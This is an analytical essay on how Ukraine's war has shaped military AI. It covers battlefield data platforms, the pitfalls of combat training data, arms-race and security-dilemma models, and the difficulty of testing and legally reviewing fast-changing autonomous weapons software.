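Ukraine wants foreign companies to use this data but not to keep it. In January 2026, it launched the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure environment built with Palantir (Gosselin-Malo, 2026, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*). It contains ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets, especially Shahed-type drones, in different weather and at different times of day. Developers train and test their programs there, so they don't need their own copies of the images.

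On 12 March 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, opened a second, broader collection of battlefield data to allies. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) described it as containing millions of labelled images from tens of thousands of combat flights, with new material added constantly. The collection appears to be the platform the ministry now calls Avengers Labs, which covers tanks, artillery and infantry as well as aircraft.

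In UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI*, ministry official Yurii Myronenko explained that developers send their training and validation code to the platform, where the training runs, and cannot copy or extract the data. They can presumably take the finished model, since a drone can't use it otherwise.

Steckler and Winter-Levy think this arrangement is shrewd. Because partners cannot download everything, they have to keep dealing with Kyiv to get fresh data. The arrangement is somewhat inconvenient for developers, however. If a model keeps mistaking a haystack for a tank, the quickest way to find out why is to look through the training images, and a locked platform makes that harder.

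Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*, reports that Britain became the first foreign partner in August and that up to 12 British defence companies can apply their own models to the data. Denmark has since joined. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Платформи Brave1 Dataroom та Avengers Labs об'єднають для створення AI-моделей* reported on 27 November that Ukraine would merge the two platforms, and that more than 130 companies had developed over 1,000 models in the Dataroom. In May, Fedorov had cited more than 100 companies and about 80 models. Officials have probably changed what they count as a model, because it's hard to see how 30 more companies could have produced 900 more models.

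Some of the British work would use wartime data for purposes outside the war. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* describes a trial that uses Ukrainian data to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors. The sensors would first guard a British defence site against spies and protesters, and might later protect airports, prisons and railways.

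In June 2026 Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company that labels data for the US government, said it had a separate and much larger collection of more than 500,000 hours of drone footage from Ukraine ready for training AI. DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026) reports that approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries can get access. They could use it to train drones to recognise vehicles or people, and the company also expects civilian uses such as deliveries.

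At 30 frames a second, 500,000 hours is 54 billion frames, more than 10,000 times as many as Avengers Labs has labelled. Either software did most of the labelling, or people labelled only a tiny share of the frames. The company's chief executive, Peter Kant, did not say where the footage came from. Kyiv may have approved its release, but if the footage reached Virginia without that approval, Ukraine has less control over its data than the locked platforms suggest.

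### How combat data can mislead

Ukraine has no jungle, coral islands or open ocean, so Kant is wrong to say that the footage covers "every weather condition, every terrain type". A program trained to find trucks on black soil and in bare tree lines may do badly over a beach in Taiwan, and only testing it there would show how badly.

A program can also learn to identify trucks by details that aren't always reliable. The Hornet, an attack drone made by a company that Eric Schmidt founded, sorts potential targets partly by details such as Russian military vehicles' black number plates and the letters V and Z that Russian troops paint on them. These details are useful on the road to Crimea, but Chinese and North Korean trucks won't have those letters, and Russian drivers can paint over them in a few minutes.

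Russian troops have painted some vehicles with high-contrast stripes like a zebra's, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). The stripes are meant to confuse programs that have learned the usual shapes and camouflage. Ukraine can photograph the striped vehicles, label the images and retrain its programs. But each new Russian disguise makes its older images a little less useful, so its stream of new footage is more valuable than its archive.

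The data can go out of date even if the enemy does nothing. Vilhurin and colleagues compared winter and spring recordings and found that small drones sounded much the same in both, but the background noise picked up by the ground-level microphones differed so much that their original program could tell the two seasons apart almost perfectly. A detector tuned in February may therefore raise more false alarms in April.

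Some failures are never properly recorded. Dmytro Vovchuk, whose Ukrainian company makes targeting software, told Reuters in a 2024 report carried by the Christian Science Monitor that his team couldn't always confirm strikes by video because of heavy jamming around valuable targets. If a jammer cuts the picture just before impact, the developers lose the footage they most need.

Suppose 100 drones attack and 40 hit. If usable video survives from 36 of the hits but only 20 of the 60 misses, the archive will contain 36 hits in 56 attacks, a success rate of 64% instead of the true 40%. A developer who relied on the archive would think the drone much better than it is, and would have few examples of the failures that need fixing.

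Labelling has a similar limitation. If a tank is hidden well enough to fool the labeller, nobody draws a box around it, and the program learns that the spot is empty. The program may get very good at finding the tanks people already find while still missing the ones they miss.

### What the AI does at the front

The ministry reports that its detection system finds 70% of the enemy targets in drone video and takes 2.2 seconds to detect a piece of equipment. This is useful if it helps a tired soldier watching several screens miss fewer targets. But the ministry doesn't give a false alarm rate, and a program that marked every object as a target would find 100% of the targets. The ministry also doesn't say who determined the total number of targets.

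In 2024 the ministry said that Avengers was detecting 12,000 targets a week, a figure that still circulates and appears in UNN's *Ukrainian military detects 12 thousand targets every week thanks to artificial intelligence*. That would be about 624,000 a year, so it almost certainly counted many of the same vehicles more than once. More recent statements give the amount of video instead. UNITED24 Media put it at roughly 50,000 streams in the spring of 2026, and the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* now gives more than 100,000 a month. The system is clearly handling more video, but there doesn't seem to be a current weekly count of targets to compare with the 12,000.

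Noah Sylvia, writing for RUSI in November 2026 after talking to people in Ukraine, found that AI there mostly does very narrow jobs, such as following an object in a video feed or helping a drone navigate without satellites. Some headquarters are experimenting with tools that suggest plans, but these help only if staff know the tools' limits and the tools receive enough reliable data, conditions Sylvia thinks are rare. Sylvia also thinks Ukraine has gained more from getting its systems to share data, particularly through Delta, than from the AI that uses that data.

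Published descriptions of the Sky Sentinel turret differ from how it is actually used. The turret is a heavy machine gun with commercial sensors and AI software, made to shoot down Shahed drones. UNITED24 Media's *AI Powered Turret That Hunts Russian Drones* presented it as autonomous, with any drone or missile approaching a Ukrainian city automatically becoming its target. The US Army's paper *Sky Sentinel* (April 2026) also described it as finding, tracking and engaging drones autonomously. But the technicians Sylvia spoke to said that people normally aim and fire it by remote control.

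The turret may still be a good buy, because at $150,000 it costs far less than a single Patriot missile and its operators can sit somewhere safe. But an American officer who read only the Army's paper would learn the wrong lesson about AI.

The turret's autonomous mode has lacked good training data. The Dataroom is supposed to supply it, so the mode could improve. Some interceptor drones are already more automated. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* reports that one shot down a Shahed with software handling 95% of the process, though that figure doesn't measure how often the drone hits. Russia is sending jet-powered drones at 500 to 600 kilometres an hour and fitting jammers to its Shaheds, so the developers will need new data for those.

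### Seventy systems and a forecast

The ministry's examples are much the same narrow jobs that Sylvia describes, though its account sounds more impressive. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* counts more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision in use against Russian targets, and 46 AI products on the Brave1 market, as of August 2026. A program on ten drones counts the same in these figures as one on 100,000. The ministry wants every drone at the front to have such software, but in June Hunder described the drones on both sides as still mostly flown by pilots.

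Tsvok, the ministry's AI chief, expects a "war of operating systems" within three to five years, which would require these separate programs to join into one network. He thinks the side that has more data and understands it better will have the advantage. Sylvia would probably agree that joining the systems is the important part, but they differ on how close Ukraine is to doing it. Tsvok can see projects that outsiders can't, but his job depends on their success. Sylvia spoke to people who use the equipment, but gives no figures for how often they use it.

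Language models are improving quickly, so the software may well be ready in three years. It will be harder to get hundreds of units, with different equipment and habits, to supply reliable data. If Tsvok is right, signs should appear by the end of 2027, such as brigades routinely acting on recommendations based on other brigades' data.

### How much the war has sped up adoption

AI has spread fast through the armies in Ukraine, even if it does narrow jobs. In 2024 Vovchuk's company had sold just over 15,000 copies of its targeting software, when Ukraine said it could make 4 million drones a year, so the copies equaled less than 0.4% of that number. Other companies were selling similar software, but it was plainly still rare. Two years later, more than 200 Ukrainian companies were making drones with AI in them. Russia has moved quickly too. According to the Institute for the Study of War's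 *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, Russian developers first showed the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on its target, in June 2024 and announced serial production the following May.

CSIS gives good reasons to credit the war with much of this. Ukraine had not made AI a priority for defence before 2022. After the invasion, its government decided to adopt commercial AI quickly, because private companies were developing it faster and better than the state could, and declined to regulate military use of the technology. Engineers could watch their products fail near the front and fix them. By contrast, the Pentagon's peacetime Replicator programme aimed to field several thousand drones between 2023 and 2025 but, according to Steckler and Winter-Levy, delivered only hundreds.

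Some of this adoption would have happened without the war. The Pentagon started Maven in 2017, and cheap, capable software would have attracted armies eventually. Nobody can say how many years sooner the war made it happen, because there is no comparable Ukraine that stayed at peace.

The borrowed software has greatly helped the crews who have it. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that autonomous navigation raised drones' success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, and that units often needed one or two drones for a target instead of eight or nine. These findings are roughly consistent, since an average hit takes about seven drones at a 15% success rate and fewer than two at 75%. Conditions must vary a great deal, and the enemy will look for countermeasures, but even half that improvement would be useful.

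Public evidence suggests that the war in Ukraine has mainly sped up the use of AI that already existed. The next strongest case is that it has supplied valuable data, because Ukraine's footage is hard to match and civilian images are a poor substitute, though much of the data's value depends on the war continuing to supply more. There is little sign so far that the war has produced new AI techniques of general importance. That judgement would have to change if civilian laboratories started borrowing methods from Ukrainian drone makers, which would probably happen first with small programs that have to work on a cheap chip with a bad camera and no connection.

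## Whether battlefield learning drives an arms race

An army can copy existing software and cheap cameras much sooner than it can match a scientific breakthrough. A war that mainly spreads AI may therefore worry other governments as much as one that produces new AI technology. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) ask whether smaller wars make a war between great powers more likely. They include wars between a great power and a lesser one, so the war in Ukraine counts. They call it "close to certain" that such wars speed up the development and spread of military AI, but "genuinely open" whether this raises the risk of a great-power war.

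### From a small war to a large one

Kempkey and colleagues first trace a chain of causes from smaller wars to larger ones. Where the evidence allows, they turn the chain into quantities to multiply, then use history and published research to judge which way each quantity is moving. For wars as testing grounds for weapons, they multiply how often great powers have a serious crisis, how often such a crisis becomes a war, and a factor for the instability that smaller wars add, which is 1 if smaller wars make no difference.

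In an invented example, if great powers had a crisis one year in ten and one crisis in fifty became a war, the risk of war would be 0.2% a year. An instability value of 1.5 would raise it to 0.3%. Kempkey and colleagues don't estimate the real instability value. They use the British government's scale of probability words, such as "likely", to say how confident they are that a quantity is rising, and they warn readers not to infer that the rise will be large.

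People who argue that battlefield learning drives an arms race have strong evidence that war spreads military AI, but weaker evidence that it advances AI. Their argument doesn't depend on new techniques, though, because a Chinese general may react to a drone that gets through jamming whether or not its software is original.

They see three ways in which an arms race could then lead to war. If AI weapons favour the attacker, each side may fear that waiting is dangerous. If the weapons leave less time for decisions in a crisis, someone may escalate by mistake. And arms races have been most dangerous between states that were already rivals, as the United States and China are. But they also note that drones may favour the defender, that the competition may not be an arms race at all, and that arms races don't reliably cause wars.

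### What Russia, Iran, North Korea and China exchange

In his SCSP study, Mick Ryan describes Russia, Iran, North Korea and China as an "adversary learning and adaptation bloc", in which all four can learn when one does. Most of his evidence is about exchanges between pairs of these countries.

The Shahed drone has spread furthest. Iran sold it to Russia, which reworked it as the Geran. Ryan cites reports that Russia has since given North Korea the knowledge to build its own version. Kempkey and colleagues write that North Korea also agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to Russia's drone factory at Alabuga, and Ryan reports that North Korean workers in Russia are learning skills for new production lines at home.

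Russia's tactics made their way back to Iran. In April 2024 Iran attacked Israel with 170 drones, 120 ballistic missiles and 30 cruise missiles, launching the drones first to draw out the air defences, much as Russia had been doing in Ukraine. Israel and its allies stopped most of the drones and missiles. The attack was less effective than Russia's, perhaps because Iran faced much better defences.

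North Korean troops learned at first hand and suffered heavy losses, which Ryan puts at around 4,000 dead and wounded. They arrived in Russia in October 2024, and by the end of the year they were fighting in Kursk, where they attacked in large groups with little support from drones or artillery. By February 2025 they had changed their formations, learned to avoid and destroy Ukrainian drones, and begun coordinating with artillery. Ryan expects the survivors' experience to improve training at home, though outsiders can't see much of what North Korea teaches its soldiers.

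China mainly contributes parts. Kempkey and colleagues cite an estimate that China supplies 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones. Ukraine also buys Chinese parts (Russia Matters, *Chinese Drone Tech Fuels Both Sides of Russia-Ukraine War*, 2025), so this trade doesn't always follow alliances.

Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Authoritarian Learning* describes a division of labour in which Russia experiments with cheap drones in combat and China turns the results into an industrial plan for autonomous swarms. Small Wars Journal's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) supports the claim about Russia. It summarises a CSIS report that found that Russia takes whatever AI tools are available, tests them in combat and spreads the ones that work. The claim about China is harder to confirm because China has not used its swarms in a war.

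*A Marriage of Convenience* (Maggard, 2026) finds that the exchange between Russia and China gives Russia the parts and machine tools it needs now, and that state arms companies in both countries also do joint research. Maggard works for C4ADS, an American group that investigates illicit trade. One case study covers launch systems for drone swarms and involves Russia's Splav and China's Norinco. Specialists connected to China's arms industry also publish papers with staff and students at Russian universities, which could keep the cooperation going long after the war.

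However, Maggard concludes that China appears to hold back when cooperation doesn't serve its own technological ambitions, and that it needs Western markets, money and technology more than it needs Russia. Sharing lessons also doesn't oblige these states to defend each other, and Russia didn't intervene when Israel attacked Iran in June 2025. Even so, RFE/RL reported in August 2026 that the four states were increasingly helping one another with resources, technology and military capabilities.

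Ukraine also passes on what it learns, through instructors at allied exercises, foreign companies that test at the front, and the data platforms it opened to partners, but it can't fully control where the knowledge goes. Kempkey and colleagues cite reports that people linked to Latin American drug cartels joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly FPV drones. Cartel drone attacks in Mexico rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, before these reports, so training in Ukraine can't explain that increase. So far the cartels seem to have gained flying skills rather than AI.

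### How China's army studies Ukraine

The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war's latest drone tactics?* (2026) says China's effort to learn from the war is the most systematic of any outside power, but is limited because China isn't fighting in it. Two American specialists quoted by Ryan call the war a "research hot spot" and say that nearly every university, think tank and military research institution in China is studying some part of it.

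Wang, whose summary of the Hohenfels exercise appeared in the Chinese military's newspaper, attributes the success of Ukraine's drone units there to specialisation, the use of drones at every stage from finding a target to checking the damage, and constant technical change. Wang describes relay drones that extend the pilots' range, overlapping patrols that keep the ground behind the front under watch, and small crews that move as soon as they have launched. Wang expects Ukraine to aim next for swarms, in which a few operators direct many drones that have machine vision.

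A glossary printed beside the article defines "low-altitude control" as dominance of the air just above the ground. According to the glossary, the fight for this control generally begins before the ground attack. This idea is more ambitious than giving each infantry company some drones, because it treats the lowest layer of the sky as something an army must win before it can advance, much as air forces have long treated the higher layers.

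Wang warns that as American and NATO forces absorb Ukraine's methods, military competition may intensify and regional conflicts may become more likely. China's army is absorbing the same methods, which the article doesn't mention, so an American officer could apply Wang's reasoning to China.

A newspaper article shows what the army wants its officers to think about, which may differ from what it trains them to do. Lee and Bondar trace lessons from Ukraine into Chinese training, procurement, hardware and unit structure. The Jamestown Foundation's *Autonomous Battlefield* reports that in simulations of a war over Taiwan, the Chinese military relied heavily on drones in several phases, ending with precise airdrops to support a landing.

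Defense One (2024) also credits the war in Ukraine with shaping China's decision in April 2024 to split its Strategic Support Force into separate forces for space, cyber operations and information. That decision is harder to attribute to the war. China's army has been rebuilding itself around networks and precision weapons since the 1991 Gulf War shocked it, and it could have made the same change without the war in Ukraine.

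Russia has begun to teach Chinese troops directly. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian site relaying a Telegraph report, says Chinese troops practised using drones alongside ground forces at Centre-2026, an exercise in Russia with more than 47,000 troops from eight countries. Russia brought over 500 drones, including the jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5. A month earlier, President Volodymyr Zelensky had said that Ukraine was shooting down only about 55% of these jet-powered drones. Chinese officers can learn a lot from crews who have flown them in combat, but nobody at the exercise was seriously trying to stop the drones.

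### The security dilemma

States can make each other less safe without wanting a war, because the steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe, and they respond in kind. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. If China builds drones to protect a landing force and the United States builds drones to sink one, each can point to the other's drones as a reason to build more. John Herz named the dilemma in 1950, and Robert Jervis set out its logic in 1978. Jervis thought it was worst when attacking was easier than defending and when nobody could tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Drones meet the second condition, because the same quadcopter can defend a beach or help an army take it.

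The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson had described such a spiral mathematically between the world wars. Call one state's level of arms x and its rival's level y. Each level then changes over time as follows:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = kx − ay + g

The constant k is how strongly a state reacts to its rival's arms, a is how strongly the cost of its own arms holds it back, and g stands for grievances and ambitions that would make it arm even against an unarmed rival. Arms stop growing when the pressure to build equals the pressure to save. If both sides have the same constants and k is smaller than a, this happens when x and y both equal g/(a − k).

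With a = 0.5, g = 1 and k = 0.4, each side's arms level settles at 10. If k rises to 0.45, each settles at 20. A reaction one-eighth stronger doubles the arms on both sides because each state also responds to the other's response. If k reaches 0.5, the levels never settle.

Learning from a war could raise k by convincing generals that an army with fewer drones than its rival will lose. It could also lower a, since cheap weapons are easier to afford. Cutting a to 0.45 for both states while leaving k at 0.4 gives the same result of 20. Both states arm more even if only the first state's k rises to 0.45. Its arms level then settles at about 13.6, and its rival's rises from 10 to about 12.9.

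The states in Richardson's model react mechanically and can't bargain, plan ahead or decide that a rival is bluffing. The model has no third country, and it counts arms without distinguishing what they do, so 1,000 interceptors are as alarming as 1,000 attack drones. High levels of arms also don't necessarily mean a high risk of war. Nobody has measured k for military AI, so although the model can show how a small change in attitudes might have large effects, it can't show that the war in Ukraine has caused such a change.

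### Spending and the arms race label

Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that states are caught in a security dilemma over AI but not in an arms race. He uses Michael Wallace's definition, under which two states of roughly equal strength are in an arms race when competition between them makes both increase military spending abnormally fast. Wallace put normal growth at 4% to 5% a year after inflation and growth in a race at more than 10%.

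The United States and China are close enough in strength for an arms race, but Scharre found that AI spending was far too small to qualify as one. One estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research at $5 billion in 2020, or 0.7% of its budget. He also objects that AI, like electricity, is a general technology that armies and civilians both use, not a weapon. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* adds that the leading AI companies are pursuing profit and are not building weapons. That distinction is now weaker, because a company that doesn't build weapons can still sell the Pentagon a language model.

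Scharre still held this view in an October 2025 interview with Rodriguez. According to her summary, AI accounts for about 1% of the Pentagon's budget, and he sees an "adoption competition" in which the military that learns to use AI best will win.

If the Pentagon's budget was about $1 trillion, 1% would be $10 billion, twice the 2020 figure, or growth of about 15% a year before adjusting for inflation. But Wallace's threshold applies to a state's whole military budget, and a small item can grow quickly without an arms race. The request of about $55 billion for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group in fiscal 2027 would be stronger evidence of one. Not all of it would pay for AI, but if Congress approved it, the 1% figure would probably be out of date.

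AI's share of a budget may also understate its importance, because software is cheap to copy. Aiming software that added $100 to the price of each of a million drones could change how an army fights, but it would cost only $100 million, or 0.01% of a $1 trillion budget.

Total military spending grew much faster in Russia, Germany and Poland in 2024 than in the United States and China. *Quantum scientists for disarmament* (2026), a manifesto, cites estimates by the Stockholm institute SIPRI that spending rose after inflation by 5.7% in the United States and 7% in China. Both rates are above Wallace's normal range but well short of an arms race. Spending rose by 38% in Russia, 28% in Germany and 31% in Poland. NATO has since adopted a target of 5% of national income, and EU countries together spent $443 billion in 2025.

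By Wallace's numbers, Europe looks more like an arms race than the Pacific does. But Russia is paying for a war, and its neighbours are rearming because it invaded one of them. They would need more shells, soldiers and air defences even if nobody had learned anything about AI. The core military part of the NATO target, 3.5% of national income by 2035, also doesn't require spending to grow by more than 10% a year. A country that starts at 2%, and whose economy grows by 1.5% a year, would have to raise spending by about 7% a year to reach it.

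In January 2026 President Trump called for a military budget of $1.5 trillion in fiscal 2027, about 50% more than the year before. If Congress provides anything close to that, the United States will be far past Wallace's threshold, and Scharre's objection will depend on whether China makes a similar increase.

Some of this spending would have happened anyway, since Maven and China's interest in swarms both predate Russia's full-scale invasion. Kempkey and colleagues accept that much of today's investment in autonomous systems may owe little to any particular war. To show that battlefield lessons caused it, researchers would need to find programmes that began or grew after a rival demonstrated a capability, and officials who cited that demonstration as the reason. Researchers can't tell from budgets alone whether a government is reacting to China's drones or replacing old equipment.

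American officials talk as if they are in a race. Lawfare quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth saying that military AI "is going to be a race" and that "speed wins". He also said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people intend. In 2021 Scharre worried that leaders who believe they are in a race may cut testing, whether or not spending figures justify calling it one. His example is the V-22, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under pressure to meet its schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

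Scharre does accept one kind of race, in speed. If one army lets software make decisions faster than people can, its rival may feel forced to do the same, even if the software's decisions are worse. He compares this to high-speed trading, where programs have caused sudden crashes before anyone could intervene. Stock exchanges can halt trading, but armies have no equivalent way to pause a war. He expects large-scale fighting at this speed to be decades away, and most drones in Ukraine still have human pilots. But a race in speed could advance a long way without being visible in military budgets.

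### Whether drones favour the defender

The war in Ukraine is somewhat reassuring. Kempkey and colleagues think cheap drones and constant surveillance there arguably favour the defender, because they have made massed armoured attacks ruinous for the attacker. Scharre said much the same to Rodriguez about the static front line.

In Richardson's model, a strong defence would lower k, because a state would need fewer arms to feel safe against a given number of enemy weapons. If k fell from 0.4 to 0.2, each side's arms would settle at about 3.3 instead of 10. By this reasoning, learning from Ukraine could slow an arms race if governments recognise how hard it is to attack.

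Drones that make it hard to capture ground may still make it easier to strike first from a distance. Iran used them against aircraft parked at American bases. Suppose two countries have 100 jets each, and either could destroy 40 of the other's on the ground in a surprise attack. Whichever attacked first would then have 100 jets against 60. In a crisis, both would have a reason to strike first, even if neither could conquer the other. Shelters and spare airfields would reduce the danger without adding any offensive weapons.

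Scharre notes that Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on drone boats and neutralised a Russian fleet whose warships cost hundreds of millions. That is encouraging for Taiwan, which an invader would have to reach by ship. An American plan called "hellscape" would fill the Taiwan Strait with drones to stop an invading fleet. But China could use drones to overload Taiwan's air defences before its ships sailed, and the wars in Ukraine and Iran have not tested which side would benefit more.

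### The drone war as a coordination failure

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026), a paper mainly about working hours and AI governance, uses game theory to explain why states might race even if they would all prefer not to. Dasdan looks for five conditions: several actors choose independently; each can either hold back or press ahead in a way that harms the others; each does better by pressing ahead, whatever the others do; all would be better off if everyone held back; and nobody can easily enforce an agreement.

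Suppose two states each score 3 if neither builds autonomous drones and 2 if both do. A state that builds them alone scores 4 and leaves its rival with 1. Each state does better by building, whatever its rival does, so both build and end up with 2 instead of 3. But if building alone scored only 2.5, each would prefer to hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same. Jervis recognised both situations. Reassurance could be enough to prevent a race in the second, but in the first a state would build even if it fully trusted its rival to hold back.

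Dasdan applies this to Ukraine, which made about 2.2 million drones in 2024 and expected to make more than 4.5 million in 2025. Each side had to match what the other sent to the front, and no authority could stop them. Jamming then pushed both sides towards autonomy. By one account Dasdan cites, about nine in ten exploding-drone strikes failed because of jamming or because the target was out of radio range.

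Dasdan offers the drone war as an illustration, "not as a confirmation". A limit on drones may not benefit both Russia and Ukraine, since Ukraine relies on them to make up for its shortage of infantry. The two countries also had no agreement on drones to break. Their behaviour in a fight for Ukraine's survival is therefore poor evidence about whether the United States and China, which are at peace, could keep to one.

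States that deal with each other year after year can also punish cheating. Suppose the scores are again 4, 3, 2 and 1, and each state values next year's score at 80% of this year's. A cheat scores 4 a year until its rival finds out and 2 a year after that, while an honest state scores 3 every year. Cheating lowers a state's total score if the rival finds out within three years, but raises it if discovery takes four. Inspectors may be able to spot a drone factory in that time, but a software update that lets the drones choose their own targets is much harder to find. For this reason, Dasdan expects the shift to autonomy to make limits harder to verify.

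### When visible lessons deter

A war that shows how an attack fails can discourage the next one. China's planners have seen the columns wrecked and ships sunk during the war in Ukraine. *The drone war in Ukraine is a warning the Indo-Pacific cannot ignore*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, argues that drones could badly damage an invading force before it gained a foothold on Taiwan.

Scharre's account of how wars start supports this up to a point. Two states are more likely to fight when they disagree about which is stronger, and AI makes such disagreements more likely because states can't count algorithms the way they count ships. Combat publicly settles some of these disagreements. For example, Russian armour failed to drive through a screen of drones, and a general who thinks armour can do so now has to explain that failure.

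Chinese authors draw some cautious lessons from Ukraine. According to the specialists Ryan quotes, they stress how complicated it is to control escalation between major powers and how devastating failure could be. But Chinese researchers have also concluded that a long war can wear down America's technological advantage if the other side has enough industry and accepts heavy casualties. RAND, an American research institute, suspects that China's army is starting to doubt whether it can keep competition with the United States from turning into war, and a government that expects war anyway has less reason to be deterred by its cost.

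Deterrence also requires Taiwan to show some of what it has, because drones that China doesn't know about can't deter it from invading. Showing too much would help Chinese engineers find a countermeasure, as Russian specialists tried to do with captured Bumblebees. Taiwan could show full warehouses, trained crews and a few successful exercises while keeping its software and radio frequencies secret. China would then have a fair idea of the losses it would suffer in a landing, but it would probably also order more interceptors.

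## Whether testing, legal review and treaties can keep up

An army that hides its software from rivals also hides it from outsiders who might spot its faults. The state that owns a fast-changing weapon therefore does most of the checking itself. It can test the weapon, have lawyers review it and accept limits on it by treaty. Ukraine's developers update software about every six weeks, but a thorough test or legal review can take months, and governments have been discussing a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2014.

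Slowness harms some checks more than others. A rule against letting software choose people as targets would still apply after a program is updated, but trial results may not, because the new version may behave differently.

### What each check does

In operational testing, ordinary troops try a weapon in realistic conditions before the army fields it widely. Engineers will already have checked, for example, that a drone flies as far as the contract requires. Operational testers then check whether a tired soldier can hit a target with it in the rain while someone jams the signal.

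The US Congress created an independent Pentagon office to oversee weapons testing in 1983, because it didn't trust the armed services to judge weapons they were keen to buy. The office's director reports to Congress as well as to the defense secretary, and a major programme normally can't go into full production until the director has reported on it. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size, and to stop using contractors. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year and said the office duplicated work the services already did.

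The cuts weakened operational testing that is independent of the services that buy the weapons, though the services still run their own trials. The saving is small, at about half of 1% of the $55 billion that the administration later requested for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group. The law was written with ships and aircraft in mind, so even before the cuts, a cheap drone bought by a colonel might never have reached the office.

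A weapons review is a state's check of whether it can lawfully use a new weapon or method of war. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires one whenever a member state studies, develops, acquires or adopts such a weapon. Lawyers ask whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether troops can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. With an AI weapon, lawyers need test results to answer the question about aiming, because they cannot tell from a program's code how often it will mistake a tractor for a tank.

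Russia and Ukraine both belong to the protocol. The United States and Israel don't, though Pentagon policy requires legal reviews. The protocol sets no deadline or method for reviews and doesn't require states to publish anything, so outsiders can't tell how many take place or how good they are. Some governments have tried to work out how to conduct these reviews for AI. Australia held expert meetings on the subject and submitted a paper about them to the Geneva talks. The paper appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

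A legal review also assesses the weapon rather than each attack made with it, so the Tomahawk missiles that hit the school in Minab would easily have passed.

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon in early 2026 still cited the 2023 version. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and leaves them to work out what is appropriate. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop.

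The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to approve some of them before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this requirement in urgent cases. It doesn't apply to weapons that attack only targets a person has selected, which would exempt most terminal guidance, or to supervised systems that defend ships and bases from sudden or massed attacks. The directive also calls for new testing when a system changes after its main operational test. Because the directive is a policy and not a law, the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress.

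### Three hundred trials

Suppose an army wants to show that a drone's software locks on to the wrong object less than 1% of the time. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of n independent trials without a failure would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls just below 5% at 299 trials. So after 299 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

For rare failures, dividing 3 by the failure rate gives the approximate number of trials, all without a failure, needed to show that a system fails less often than that. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. If one failure occurs, testers need 473 trials in total, rather than about 300, to show that the rate is below 1%.

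A good weapon can easily fail this test. Software that fails once in 200 attempts, half the failure rate the army allows, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. An army that wants to avoid rejecting good software needs to run more trials or accept less certainty.

Testers could feasibly run 300 trials of a cheap drone in six weeks. That is about seven a day, and they can reuse the same drone if it carries no explosive and breaks off before impact. With munitions that cost $30,000 each and survive only one flight, the same trials would cost about $9 million for every version.

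Testing for varied conditions is harder, because 300 flights over one sunny field don't show much about how a drone performs in fog. If the army wants the same assurance separately for clear weather, fog, snow, darkness and heavy jamming, it needs about 1,500 trials, or 36 a day. The range also needs objects the drone might lock on to by mistake, such as school buses, because trials with only tanks can't reveal that error.

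### Four versions behind

If a review takes six months and developers release a new version every six weeks, troops will be using version 5 by the time reviewers finish with version 1.

Hiring more reviewers would only partly help. With five teams working in parallel, the army could review every version, but each review would still take six months. Troops who waited for it would be using six-month-old software against an enemy that sometimes responds within days. If they didn't wait, reviewers would find faults only in a version the troops had already stopped using.

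The army can keep up by shortening reviews or by needing fewer of them. Both depend on how much it can carry over from its review of the last version.

### When earlier results still count

If engineers change only a drone's radio frequency, the earlier trials of its target recognition still count. Testers have to check the new link and make sure the radio doesn't interfere with the camera or the motors, which might take an afternoon.

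Earlier trials are a much less reliable guide to how a system will perform after developers retrain its neural network. Training adjusts numbers throughout the network, so a program that has just learned to recognise tanks with zebra stripes may have become worse at recognising buses. Nobody can rule this out by reading a list of the changes.

Testers can look for differences between the old and new versions by running both on the same recorded video, which a computer could do overnight. If the two give identical answers on 10,000 clips, testers can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than 0.03% of clips like these. The new version can fail only where the old one failed or where the two disagree, so if the old failure rate was below 1%, the new one is below 1.03%. Confidence in this combined result is somewhat lower, but at least 90%.

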